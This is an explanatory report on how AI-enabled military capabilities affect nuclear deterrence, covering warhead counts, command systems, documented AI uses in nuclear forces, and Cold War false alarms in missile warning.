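# How AI-enabled military capabilities affect nuclear deterrence among nine nuclear-armed states

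## What are the nine arsenals, and what keeps a nuclear balance stable?

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Nine states have these weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Deterrence between them depends on a would-be attacker's belief that enough of the other side's weapons would survive a first strike, and that someone would still be able to order their use. All nine states are modernising their arsenals and investing in artificial intelligence (AI) for their armed forces, mostly for non-nuclear tasks such as sorting satellite pictures, steering vehicles, planning strikes and attacking networks. Some of these uses could weaken that belief, and how much depends on what weapons each state has, where it keeps them and how fast it could fire them.

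### The arsenals in January 2026

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the latest annual count from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), puts the world total at 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these are in military stockpiles, meaning armed forces could use them. The other 2,442 are retired American, Russian and French warheads awaiting dismantlement. Of the stockpiled warheads, 4,012 are deployed, either on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and the rest are in storage. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads are on high alert, mounted on ballistic missiles that crews could launch within minutes.

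The table's warhead and launcher figures come from Kristensen and Korda. The policy columns draw on *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* by two other SIPRI researchers, Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025). That paper gives examples rather than a full list, so a dash means only that it does not mention the state on that point.

| State | Stockpile | Deployed | On high alert | Delivery systems | First-use policy | Who can authorise use |
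|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | With Russia, nearly all of the world total | 400 silo missiles, 14 missile submarines, 65 bombers, fighter aircraft | Reserves the right to first use | President alone |
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | With the US, nearly all of the world total | 324 silo and mobile long-range launchers, 13 missile submarines, 60 bombers, many shorter-range systems | Reserves the right to first use | President alone |
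| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | A small number | 4 missile submarines | – | – |
| France | 290 | 280 | A small number | 4 missile submarines, 50 aircraft with cruise missiles | – | President alone |
| China | 620 | 34 | Possibly a few, at times | 775 land-based launchers (some conventional), 6 missile submarines, 20 bombers | No first use | Possibly a collective body |
| India | 190 | 12 | Possibly a few, at times | 88 land-based launchers, 48 aircraft, 3 missile submarines | No first use | – |
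| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | None known | 126 land-based launchers, 36 aircraft | – | – |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 | None known | Land-based missiles, from short-range to intercontinental | – | – |
| Israel | 90 | 0 | None known | 50 land-based missiles, about 50 aircraft, probably submarine-launched cruise missiles | None declared; Israel does not acknowledge the arsenal | – |
| World | 9,745 | 4,012 | 2,100–2,200 | | | |

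The United States and Russia own about 83 per cent of the usable warheads, but a larger arsenal is not always a readier one. France has less than half as many warheads as China but deploys eight times as many. Pakistan keeps its warheads in separate storage and, as far as outsiders can tell, so does Israel. China has built more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, but its warheads would fill only some of them. Kristensen and Korda assign about 150 warheads to 320 silo launchers of one type. Anyone planning to destroy those missiles would not know which silos held warheads and would have to aim at them all.

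The two largest nuclear forces also do not keep all their missile warheads on high alert. The United States has about 1,370 warheads on ballistic missiles and Russia about 1,596, close to 3,000 together. Even if every warhead on high alert in the world belonged to them, at least a quarter of these missile warheads would not be on high alert.

These totals are inexact. Kristensen and Korda build them from reports, observations of each state's forces, and estimates of how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium each state has made. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put the Russian stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, whereas Kristensen and Korda think 4,400 more likely. That gap of 200 is larger than the whole Indian arsenal. Their own Russian figure rose by about 90 in a year, largely because they revised their estimate of how many warheads are assigned to short-range weapons.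 The North Korean figure of 60 is a guess at how many warheads the country has assembled, and it has enough material for at least 90. The estimate of 34 deployed Chinese warheads is based partly on private remarks by US officials, and the estimate of 12 deployed Indian warheads is inferred from submarine patrols and from missiles that now travel in sealed canisters.

Official statements do not always help either. The British government said in 2010 that it would cut its stockpile to no more than 180 warheads, but the stockpile seems to have stayed at about 225. Britain has since stopped publishing its numbers, and France did the same in March 2026, when President Macron also ordered an increase in warheads.

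### The end of New START

Until February 2026, the American and Russian figures were more reliable because the New START treaty required both governments to exchange data, from which outsiders learned a good deal about deployments. The two countries signed the treaty in 2010 and extended it in 2021. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic (roughly, long-range) warheads and 700 deployed launchers, according to *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026), from the Vietnamese news site Soha. It did not limit shorter-range weapons, of which Russia has about 1,794.

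New START expired on 5 February 2026 and nothing replaced it. Kristensen and Korda now assume that Russia's deployed forces remain close to the numbers reported under the treaty. That assumption is reasonable for a year or so but will become less reliable over time.

The offers that followed mostly led nowhere. Lewis and Stein (2026), in the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the United States and Russia talked. After the six months, the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), reported that Moscow had offered to keep the limits, that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and that the two were not talking. On 19 November the presidents of all three countries met in Shenzhen and committed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their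 declaration contains no dates or mechanisms, according to the Mexican outlet Rotativo in *Una guerra nuclear no puede ganarse, firman China, EU y Rusia* (2026).

SIPRI, in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), expects both countries to deploy more warheads, and the quickest way is to put more of them on existing missiles. The United States has about 800 warheads for its 400 silo missiles but has loaded only one on each.

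### Why one warhead per missile is safer than ten

That last detail affects how tempting it is to shoot first. In a simplified case with invented numbers and perfect aim, two rivals each have 100 missiles in silos, with one warhead per missile. To destroy the other side's silos, an attacker must use all 100 of its warheads. Neither side then has any missiles left, and the attacker has gained nothing.

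If each missile instead carries ten warheads that can hit different targets, ten missiles are enough to attack all 100 silos. Such warheads are called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. The attacker destroys 1,000 warheads and still has 90 missiles, while its rival has none. Either side could do this, and each knows the other could, so in a crisis both have a reason to fire first even if neither wants a war. Kristensen and Korda make the same point about real forces. They note that one MIRVed missile can destroy the warheads in up to ten silos, which puts leaders under pressure to launch early.

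Strategic stability is a situation in which no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first, even in a crisis. The first case is stable and the second is not, though the two sides have equal forces in both. Stability therefore depends on the retaliation an attacker would still have to fear after striking first, and has little to do with parity.

The attack in the example is counterforce, meaning an attack on an opponent's nuclear forces and the systems that command them. It aims to destroy the opponent's second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Britain has the simplest version of this capability. It keeps at least one missile submarine at sea at all times, with about 40 warheads aboard. That submarine would survive even if an attacker destroyed every British base. This depends on the attacker not knowing where the submarine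 is, so any claim that AI will make submarines or mobile launchers easier to find also bears on nuclear stability.

### Warning, command and the minutes available

A country cannot hide a missile in a silo, but it can fire the missile before incoming warheads arrive. To do that, it needs satellites, radars and analysis that give early warning of an attack. China is building such a system now. According to a US Department of Defense assessment reported by Kristensen and Korda, Chinese infrared satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre in three to four minutes, after which large ground radars can probably confirm the detection. Russia and the United States already require two independent kinds of detection before they treat an attack as real, so that they don't mistake a fault in one sensor for an attack.

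Launch on warning means firing when sensors detect an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. Russia and the United States both maintain this posture, France does not, and the Pentagon has assessed since 2022 that China is moving towards it. It is an effective answer to the silo problem, but it requires a leader to decide within minutes on sensor data alone, before any explosion has confirmed that the data is right.

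Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, networks and procedures, from sensor to weapon, through which a state watches over its nuclear weapons and orders their use. When a French president, who decides alone, orders a strike, NC3 carries the order to a submarine on patrol. A submarine that survives an attack but never receives an order does not retaliate, so counterforce planners care about command links as much as about missiles.

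China and India have no-first-use policies, which commit them to using nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack. China reaffirmed its policy in a white paper in November 2025, while it was loading missiles into new silos and working on its warning satellites. On paper, launch on warning is compatible with no first use, since the launch answers an attack already in flight. But if the warning is false, even a government that sincerely made the promise would use nuclear weapons first, believing that it was retaliating.

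Chernavskikh and Palayer argue that states which store warheads apart from their launchers, such as China and India, take longer to fire and so are less likely to fire by mistake. They see a similar benefit in requiring several people to approve a launch order, as China may do, rather than leaving it to one leader. Separate storage also has a weakness, since an attacker may hope to destroy the warheads before they are mounted on missiles. Chernavskikh and Palayer were writing in June 2025, and Kristensen and Korda now think that both countries may have begun to put a small number of warheads on operational forces in peacetime. Most Chinese and Indian warheads still seem to be stored separately.

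### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Nuclear escalation occurs when a conventional conflict crosses a threshold that one side considers critical and ends in nuclear use. Chernavskikh and Palayer follow the usual practice of dividing it into three kinds, based on what the escalating state intended.

Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it. A government that is losing a conventional war may use a nuclear weapon to halt the offensive or frighten its opponent into stopping. It may also fire because it thinks an attack on its own nuclear forces is about to begin. This is the danger in the silo example, and it can arise without malfunction or irrationality if the situation is bad enough.

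Accidental escalation comes from a mistake or an unauthorised act, such as a launch on a false alarm. In the best-known near miss, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov chose not to pass on a warning of an incoming attack, and the warning proved false.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state acts deliberately but does not expect its action to escalate the conflict, usually because it does not see that it is crossing a line its rival has drawn. This is the kind of escalation that matters most for conventional AI. China's DF-26 intermediate-range missile is an example. China has about 300 launchers for it, and Kristensen and Korda think that a third of them have a nuclear role. Suppose that the United States starts bombing DF-26 launchers in a conventional war to protect its ships. American commanders think they are fighting a conventional campaign, but Chinese commanders see part of their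 nuclear force being destroyed and have to consider whether the United States will attack the rest.

The DF-26 is a case of entanglement, the sharing of bases, missiles, satellites or command links by nuclear and conventional forces. Entanglement is very common. Five states (China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia) field missiles that can carry either kind of warhead, and seven of the nine fly aircraft that can. A state that sees such a missile coming also cannot tell which kind it carries. Satellites can be entangled too. The early-warning satellites that the United States relies on to detect a nuclear attack also detect conventional missiles and can trigger its missile defences. An enemy that blinded them for purely conventional reasons would also blind the nuclear warning system.

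The three labels can apply to the same event. If a state hits a rival's radar for conventional reasons, and the rival mistakes this for the start of a disarming strike and launches, the launch is deliberate for the rival and inadvertent for the state that hit the radar. The meaning of any claim that AI raises "escalation risk" therefore depends on whose intentions it is about.

### What AI adds, and where

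"AI-enabled" is a loose term. The military uses that bear on nuclear weapons fall into five groups:

- Analysis of sensor data: software that goes through satellite images, radar returns or underwater sound and flags, for instance, a truck that looks like a missile launcher.
- Decision support: systems that organise information for commanders, predict events or recommend actions.
- Autonomy in vehicles and weapons: drones, uncrewed boats and munitions that can find their way or their target when jamming has cut the link to an operator.
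- Cyber operations: finding and exploiting weaknesses in an opponent's networks, or closing one's own.
- Battle management: matching a large number of targets to the sensors and weapons available, as a missile defence must do in a very short time.

In the summary of its 2026 yearbook, SIPRI (2026) describes AI-assisted targeting, autonomous weapons, drone swarms and cyber operations as routine in current armed conflicts.

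A state can put such tools outside its nuclear forces or inside them, either in NC3 or in the vehicles that deliver the warheads. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate on its own once deployed, is one such vehicle. Outsiders know little about NC3. Kristensen and Korda say that AI now contributes to many NC3 systems, and that analysts assume it supports maintenance, training and routine monitoring, not targeting or launch decisions. Public debate has concentrated on the use of AI inside nuclear forces, and just over half of the nine states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

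AI can also affect the nuclear balance through conventional forces, where most of the money goes. Even if all nine states kept AI out of their nuclear systems, they could still use it to search imagery for an opponent's mobile launchers and pass the coordinates to a conventional missile crew. They could use it to break into a satellite network that carries both ordinary military traffic and nuclear warning data. Their generals could also fight a conventional war on the advice of software that speeds up every decision, leaving a leader with less time to decide whether to use nuclear weapons and a picture of the enemy put together largely by machines. The state facing these forces would worry about whether its own nuclear weapons would survive, even if its opponent's nuclear command was free of AI.

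Something like this has already happened, on a small scale and without a nuclear-armed attacker. Chernavskikh and Palayer point to several occasions on which Ukraine used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. A ban on AI in nuclear command would not have covered those drones. Russia had about 67 nuclear-capable strategic bombers before 2025 and has about 60 now, after Ukrainian drone attacks damaged several. Its 2024 nuclear doctrine puts more weight on air attacks as a possible ground for nuclear use and mentions uncrewed aircraft.

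Fear of a first strike can do harm even when it is unfounded. A government that believes its opponent's search and strike systems can find and destroy its nuclear weapons may disperse them, raise their alert level or shorten its chain of command, and each of those steps makes a mistake more likely. An attacker that overrates its own systems may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

Chernavskikh and Palayer expect large and varied arsenals to stay relatively secure in the near term, because destroying hardened silos, scattered airbases and submarines takes a great many weapons even once these targets are found. Smaller and less varied forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. This judgement rests on reasoning rather than measurement, but the figures for the two extremes lend it some support. The United States has about 970 warheads aboard its submarines,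 and would still have most of them after losing every silo and every bomber. North Korea has perhaps 60 warheads and no operational missile submarine, so all the forces it would retaliate with are on land.

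## Where is AI already used in nuclear forces and their command systems?

Most of the publicly known AI in nuclear forces does support work, such as helping crews inspect bombers and helping laboratories model warheads. Public evidence does not show AI taking part in launch decisions, but this offers limited reassurance because governments keep their command systems secret. Militaries also automated some steps around a launch decades ago, long before machine learning was good enough to be considered for them.

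### Perimeter and other automation from the Cold War

Many parts of the nuclear infrastructure have run automatically since the 1960s, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) by Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who helped draft the Pentagon's current rules on autonomous weapons. The older software follows rules that programmers wrote in advance, while machine-learning programs learn patterns from examples, such as thousands of satellite pictures. Horowitz adds that once machines can do something, people soon stop calling it AI and treat it as ordinary computing. An inventory of AI in nuclear forces therefore misses a good deal of automation that raises the same worries.

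The best-known example is Perimeter, a Soviet system that many people know as Dead Hand. It addressed a weakness described above: a first strike on Moscow might kill everyone entitled to order retaliation and leave the missiles intact but useless. By most accounts it worked like this:

1. The system watched for signs of a nuclear attack.
2. If it detected one, it alerted the General Staff, the Soviet high command, and waited for a response.
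3. If no response came, it passed the authority to launch down to local commanders.
4. It then fired communication rockets, which gave officers on watch the order to launch at the United States.

Horowitz reports disagreement about how Perimeter functioned and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Part of the evidence comes from two interviews, in 1990 and 1993, with a retired Soviet general and another insider. The dispute matters because Perimeter was an emergency method of passing on orders if the officers at the end of the chain could refuse them. Otherwise, it came close to a machine that retaliates by itself. On the usual account, it could start a war by mistake only if a false detection coincided with silence from the General Staff, which a serious enough communications failure might cause. It is not publicly known whether Russia has since added machine learning to the system.

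The United States automated a narrower part of the process. A person had to activate its Emergency Action Message system, which then carried the launch order to dispersed commanders without further human help. Neither country used machine learning in these systems.

### Official documents and trade reports

*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a survey for SIPRI, contains the fullest public inventory of newer uses. Saalman compared official documents with technical, media and industry reports, and the two kinds of source describe AI use differently.

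The US government has published by far the most about AI and nuclear forces, with China's government a distant second. India's government has published almost nothing. A July 2022 report from its Department of Defence Production covers AI uses from logistics to autonomous weapons but does not contain the word "nuclear". Indian officials whom Saalman interviewed in 2018 refused to discuss the subject.

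Trade and technical reports are more evenly spread across the three countries, and Saalman thinks they make a better basis for comparison. But many originate with companies trying to sell products, for which "AI-enabled" is a selling point. Saalman also set out to list the systems with the strongest potential for AI, so many of her entries describe what AI could do for a missile or an aircraft rather than what it does now. She acknowledges that the exact nature of the AI is often unclear.

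### Maintenance, production and simulation

The strongest evidence of AI use concerns weapons maintenance. In March 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US warheads, published a strategy for using AI in nuclear deterrence. Under the strategy, AI would speed up the simulations used to design parts, compare inspection data with those simulations when certifying what the factories produce, and monitor the ageing stockpile. OpenAI said in January 2025 that its models would be available to as many as 15,000 scientists in the American national laboratories. One model would run on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, where some of the work would concern nuclear weapons security.

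The evidence for China is more indirect. The Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which Saalman counts among the institutions with a pronounced role in the nuclear force, has published AI research on materials and on simulating debris from very fast collisions. This work could serve weapons design, but the papers don't establish that it does. In February 2025, the director of an Indian defence laboratory said AI was helping to streamline missile production, according to a defence news site cited by Saalman. The missiles included the Agni and Prithvi, which can both carry nuclear warheads.

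Some AI has entered nuclear forces through aircraft maintenance, without anyone needing to decide to put it there. Maintenance crews have used small drones to scan the surface of the American B-52H bomber, which carries nuclear or conventional weapons, for damage. The office that manages the F-35 fighter chose a commercial AI platform to predict which parts will fail. One version of the F-35 can deliver nuclear bombs, so the same software helps keep a nuclear delivery aircraft flying.

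The evidence on AI in planning is less clear. Saalman found indications that analysis software helps plan B-52 missions, but no detail on whether these include nuclear missions. In China, a company that supplies the armed forces sells an AI wargame, and military researchers have connected an experimental system to two commercial language models to teach it about unpredictable human enemies. China's armed forces also use the DeepSeek models for non-combat support. Saalman includes these examples because of what they might lead to, and none of the reports ties them to nuclear planning.

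### Reading sensor data and guarding networks

According to trade reports, AI has a larger role in intelligence analysis. In 2020 Chinese military units and space institutes ordered software to analyse satellite images and merge data from several sensors. In 2022 a report credited China's commercial Jilin-1 satellite with 95 per cent precision in identifying small objects, and another Chinese satellite tracked the American aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. India's Rafale fighters, which analysts list among its nuclear delivery aircraft, have a French processor that reportedly handles airborne imagery up to 100 times faster than earlier models. The US Air Force announced plans in 2023 to fit B-52s with sensor pods that use AI.

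These are all general-purpose tools that can be used to watch a port or a battlefield. They become nuclear tools when they are used to watch missile bases, and examining the hardware does not show whether anyone has used them that way.

Cybersecurity is the only use of AI that analysts tie specifically to nuclear command. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, interviewed by War on the Rocks (2026), cited the protection of NC3 networks as an example of continuing progress. They also said that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to intelligence analysis, planning, operations and office work. China's armed forces reportedly commissioned an AI platform in 2020 to detect cyber threats, but nothing links that contract to nuclear networks.

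### Missile guidance

Ballistic missiles seem to contain little AI. Saalman found no explicit mention of it for the Trident missiles on American submarines. A Trident adjusts its navigation in flight by sighting the stars, and the silo-based Minuteman III relies mainly on sensors that measure its own motion. Both are highly automated, but neither learns. Chinese writing on military AI does not feature China's submarine-launched missiles either, and India's new multiple-warhead missiles are not thought to use AI to separate their warheads. This lack of evidence is more informative for the United States than for China or India, because the American government publishes so much about its other uses of AI.

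China's shorter-range and manoeuvring weapons are better candidates for AI. Pattern recognition would help the DF-26, which has both nuclear and conventional roles, to hit a moving ship. Automated control would help a hypersonic glide vehicle, which steers through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound, to avoid interceptors. These are reasons to expect AI in such weapons, but the closest thing to a documented project is defensive. Researchers at a Chinese air force academy said in 2022 that they had used AI to predict the path of a hypersonic weapon.

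### Vehicles without crews

The United States has flown AI-piloted aircraft alongside crewed ones that can carry nuclear weapons. Software flew the experimental Valkyrie drone in formation with an F-15E, and in May 2024 the Secretary of the Air Force rode in a modified F-16 that AI flew in a mock dogfight against a human-piloted F-16. None of these experiments involved nuclear missions. India has not assigned a nuclear role to the Ghatak, the combat drone it is developing. Saalman describes China's CJ-10 cruise missile as purportedly able to carry a nuclear warhead and potentially using AI.

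Russia's Poseidon, by contrast, was meant to carry nuclear weapons from the start. President Putin said in 2018 that it would carry "massive nuclear ordnance". Horowitz considers it closer to a torpedo than to a submarine. In theory it could wait for years near an enemy coast. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so operators on shore could not steer it continuously, and it would have to navigate by itself for long periods. Russia has not explained how it navigates or whether it uses machine learning to do so.

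Poseidon, the most autonomous nuclear weapon that any state has announced, is also unfinished, or at least unproven. In spring 2026, Horowitz described a controversy over whether it exists and, if it does, how close it is to deployment. Kristensen and Korda, in their 2026 count, treat it as a weapon that Russia has not yet deployed.

Uncrewed nuclear vehicles appeal to states that fear a first strike. With no crew to feed or rest, a bomber refuelled in the air could stay up for weeks or months and a submarine could stay at sea for years, and both would be harder to destroy there than at a base. But nobody on board could notice if something was wrong. Horowitz expects most governments to reject such vehicles because they value control over nuclear weapons more than endurance, though he acknowledges that Russia is a large exception. Russian sources have also speculated about uncrewed nuclear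 bombers. The United States considered uncrewed nuclear missions for its new B-21 bomber and rejected the idea. General Robin Rand, who then led the Air Force's nuclear command, said in 2016 that he liked "the man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions.

### Inside the command system

"AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) is a broad term, since the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), by a retired US Air Force general, lists the five functions of nuclear command in American doctrine: managing the forces, planning their use, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces to carry out the decision. The documented uses of AI fall under managing the forces, though some may extend to planning and monitoring. No documented use falls under deciding or directing.

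Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. Other statements by American officials make that hard to accept as it stands. The Air Force's Nuclear Weapons Center lists places where AI could go, among them radio receivers for launch orders and the voice link on which the president would confer with advisers. A list of possibilities does not show that AI is there, but it does suggest interest. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear arms, goes further in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. He calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong, because AI has to run throughout the system and will greatly help early warning. In his view the line belongs at the decision to use the weapons. (Whether AI would in fact improve warning is a separate question,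 which the next section takes up.)

US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear operations and is responsible for the NC3 enterprise (Congressional Research Service, 2026), has said something similar. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He promised that people would keep authority and remain involved in every action critical to a launch decision. He also spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", which implies that little AI had reached those systems by early 2025 and that the command wanted more.

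Admiral Richard Correll took over US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in December 2025. According to Salem's *STRATCOM*, a trade newsletter report, he told the command's 2026 symposium that the Pentagon was modernising NC3 and also integrating AI and autonomous systems. He listed these as parallel tasks, so it is unclear how far they overlap. In August 2026 he talked mostly about war in general. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that he called for autonomous systems to work under human control and for better protection of the information behind commanders' decisions. Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026) reports that he named AI among the technologies that spread a war's effects far beyond the battlefield.

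For China and India, the available evidence describes the nuclear chain of command but does not show whether AI is used in it. According to a report that Saalman cites, Chinese nuclear orders are expected to go directly from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, bypassing the regional joint commands. India's only detailed official account, from 2003, gives the power to authorise nuclear use to a Political Council under the prime minister, advised by an Executive Council under the national security adviser. AI could help prepare that advice, or sift the data from China's growing network of radars and satellites. Saalman thinks the Chinese use is likely on general grounds, but she has no document confirming it.

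SIPRI's judgement that AI has only a supporting role in NC3 is therefore an assumption, and The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse* (2026), a report on the institute's latest yearbook, mentions growing uncertainty about it. The assumption fits the American record and Horowitz's view that armed forces are reluctant to give up control of their most destructive weapons. But nobody has inspected these systems, and Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official who spoke alongside McGuire, calls the integration of AI into both the American and Chinese armed forces a well-kept secret. SIPRI itself says nuclear-armed states have become more opaque in recent years.

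Even an accurate inventory of NC3 would miss AI that could influence nuclear decisions from outside those systems. Shanahan considers it almost certain that states will put AI into the systems around nuclear command, such as surveillance sensors, conventional weapons and intelligence networks. For example, an analyst might use a language model to summarise reports about a rival's bases, and the summary might feed into a briefing on nuclear options without the recipients knowing that AI had shaped it. Shanahan wants American leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to such an assessment.

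### The states about which almost nothing is known

Saalman's survey covers three of the nine states. Public information on Russia is limited to Perimeter, Poseidon and speculation. Britain and France have joined the United States in promising human control over nuclear use, but that promise leaves open whether their support systems use AI. Their aircraft provide only limited evidence. Thales, the French electronics company, has added AI to a reconnaissance pod for the Rafale, and France arms some of its Rafales with nuclear cruise missiles. Britain plans to buy 12 nuclear-capable F-35As, which would presumably come with the maintenance software chosen for the American programme. It is unknown whether either country uses AI in its submarines or in the links that carry launch orders to them.

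There is even less public evidence for Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Outsiders cannot say whether these states use AI in their nuclear forces at all, for example to maintain missiles, sort radar data or plan strikes. Israel is the most difficult case because its government does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it is unlikely to publish a policy on the software that runs them.

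## Would AI make warning of a nuclear attack more reliable?

AI could probably prevent some false alarms, mainly those caused by sensors misidentifying something harmless as a missile. It would help less with faults in the computers and communication links behind the sensors, and it could add a new kind of fault if a single program interpreted the data from every sensor. Chris McGuire's claim that AI will greatly help early warning therefore holds for only some kinds of failure, and the false alarms of the Cold War help show which.

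### From sensor to president

The most detailed public description of the American chain is an old one. It comes from two US senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, who had investigated a run of false alarms. In outline:

1. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a missile's engine shortly after launch.
2. Ground radars pick up the missile itself, several minutes later if it is an intercontinental one. They depend on a different physical effect, so whatever fools the satellite should not fool the radar.
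3. Computers process the data and send it to command posts, of which there were four in 1980.
4. Duty officers at those posts confer. If they can't dismiss the warning, senior commanders join them, and at the last stage so does the president.

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, but the president has only a small part of that time to decide whether to retaliate. Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, put it at three to seven minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. A missile from a submarine near the coast leaves even less time. When a radar reported one off Oregon in October 1979, Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, wondered what to do with "the remaining four or five minutes" (National Security Archive, *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone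 Call*, 2022).

Nearly all missile flights between India and Pakistan would be short. Delhi and Islamabad are roughly 690 kilometres apart. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at the most efficient angle lands after √(2 × distance ÷ g) seconds, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. That gives a little over six minutes, plus perhaps another minute for the engine's burn. (The same formula gives 24 minutes for 10,000 kilometres, so it is a rough but reasonable estimate.) The Pentagon describes a Chinese warning system that alerts a command centre three to four minutes after launch. A system that fast would leave an Indian or Pakistani leader about three minutes, with no time to wait for a second sensor. Most Indian warheads and, it seems, all Pakistani ones are in storage, so hardly any could be in the air before the first impact, though six minutes'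 warning could get a leader to a shelter or a few aircraft off a runway.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet warning bunker south of Moscow when his computer reported the launch of an American missile, then of four more. Tensions were high, and the United States was preparing to put new nuclear missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). Petrov decided that the warning was false, mainly because a real first strike would have been a barrage, not five missiles, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. He also distrusted the satellites. Ground radars, which should have detected the missiles some minutes later, showed nothing. The satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches.

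Accounts differ on what Petrov told his superiors. *The man who saved the world*, a page from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, says he broke procedure by not informing them, while Horowitz says he reported a malfunction. Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. That may overstate the risk, since his superiors would also have considered that the radars had detected nothing, but nobody can know how they would have interpreted this.

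The American false alarms had more varied causes. In October 1979, a radar mistook an old rocket body, about to fall out of orbit, for a submarine-launched missile. On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack somehow fed into the live displays of NORAD, the joint US–Canadian warning command. What looked like an all-out strike appeared at four command centres at once, so the operators had no reason to suspect a local glitch, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. After six minutes the satellites had still not confirmed any missiles, and the leaders decided against retaliation, according to another Union of Concerned Scientists account. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce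 the exact failure.

In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from a submarine near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training, and the predicted path of one looked threatening enough for American commanders to call a high-level conference.

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts test messages that listed zero attacking missiles. On 3 June 1980 a failing 46-cent chip changed some of the zeros to twos, and the screens at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The duty officers soon concluded that the data was false, because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different figures. Engineers changed the software to catch a repeat,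 but the change failed when the error recurred three days later, and the crews started their engines again. In the Department of Defense memorandum *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown described these events to Carter and admitted that they had further weakened his confidence in the computers.

One of these alarms woke Brzezinski at three in the morning. Odom phoned to tell him that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then that the number was 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom phoned again to say that the other warning systems had detected no missiles. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to 9 November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The June alarm began at 2.26 a.m., which is consistent with Kimball's date.

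Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to war in June 1980, because people had caught the machines' errors. Brown also trusted "human safeguards". The political scientist Scott Sagan is less reassured, according to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument. He thinks the same alarm could have gone further if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, and that officials preferred to blame a chip or the wrong tape rather than the way they had built the system. GAO, Congress's auditor, partly supports him. Its inquiry after the alarms, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, blamed poor management and the attempt to adapt inadequate computers to the job.

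### How far to believe an alarm

Even a very accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. The figures that follow are invented to show the arithmetic.

Suppose a warning system repeatedly judges whether an attack is under way, and each time the chance that one is under way is 1 in 100,000. It detects every attack, but when there is none it raises a false alarm 1 time in 10,000. In 100 million judgements, it would detect 1,000 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be real. In general, if p is the chance of an attack, d the chance of detecting it and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f).

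| Illustrative case | Chance of attack | False-alarm rate | Real alarms per 100 million occasions | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 9% |
| Better sensor | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
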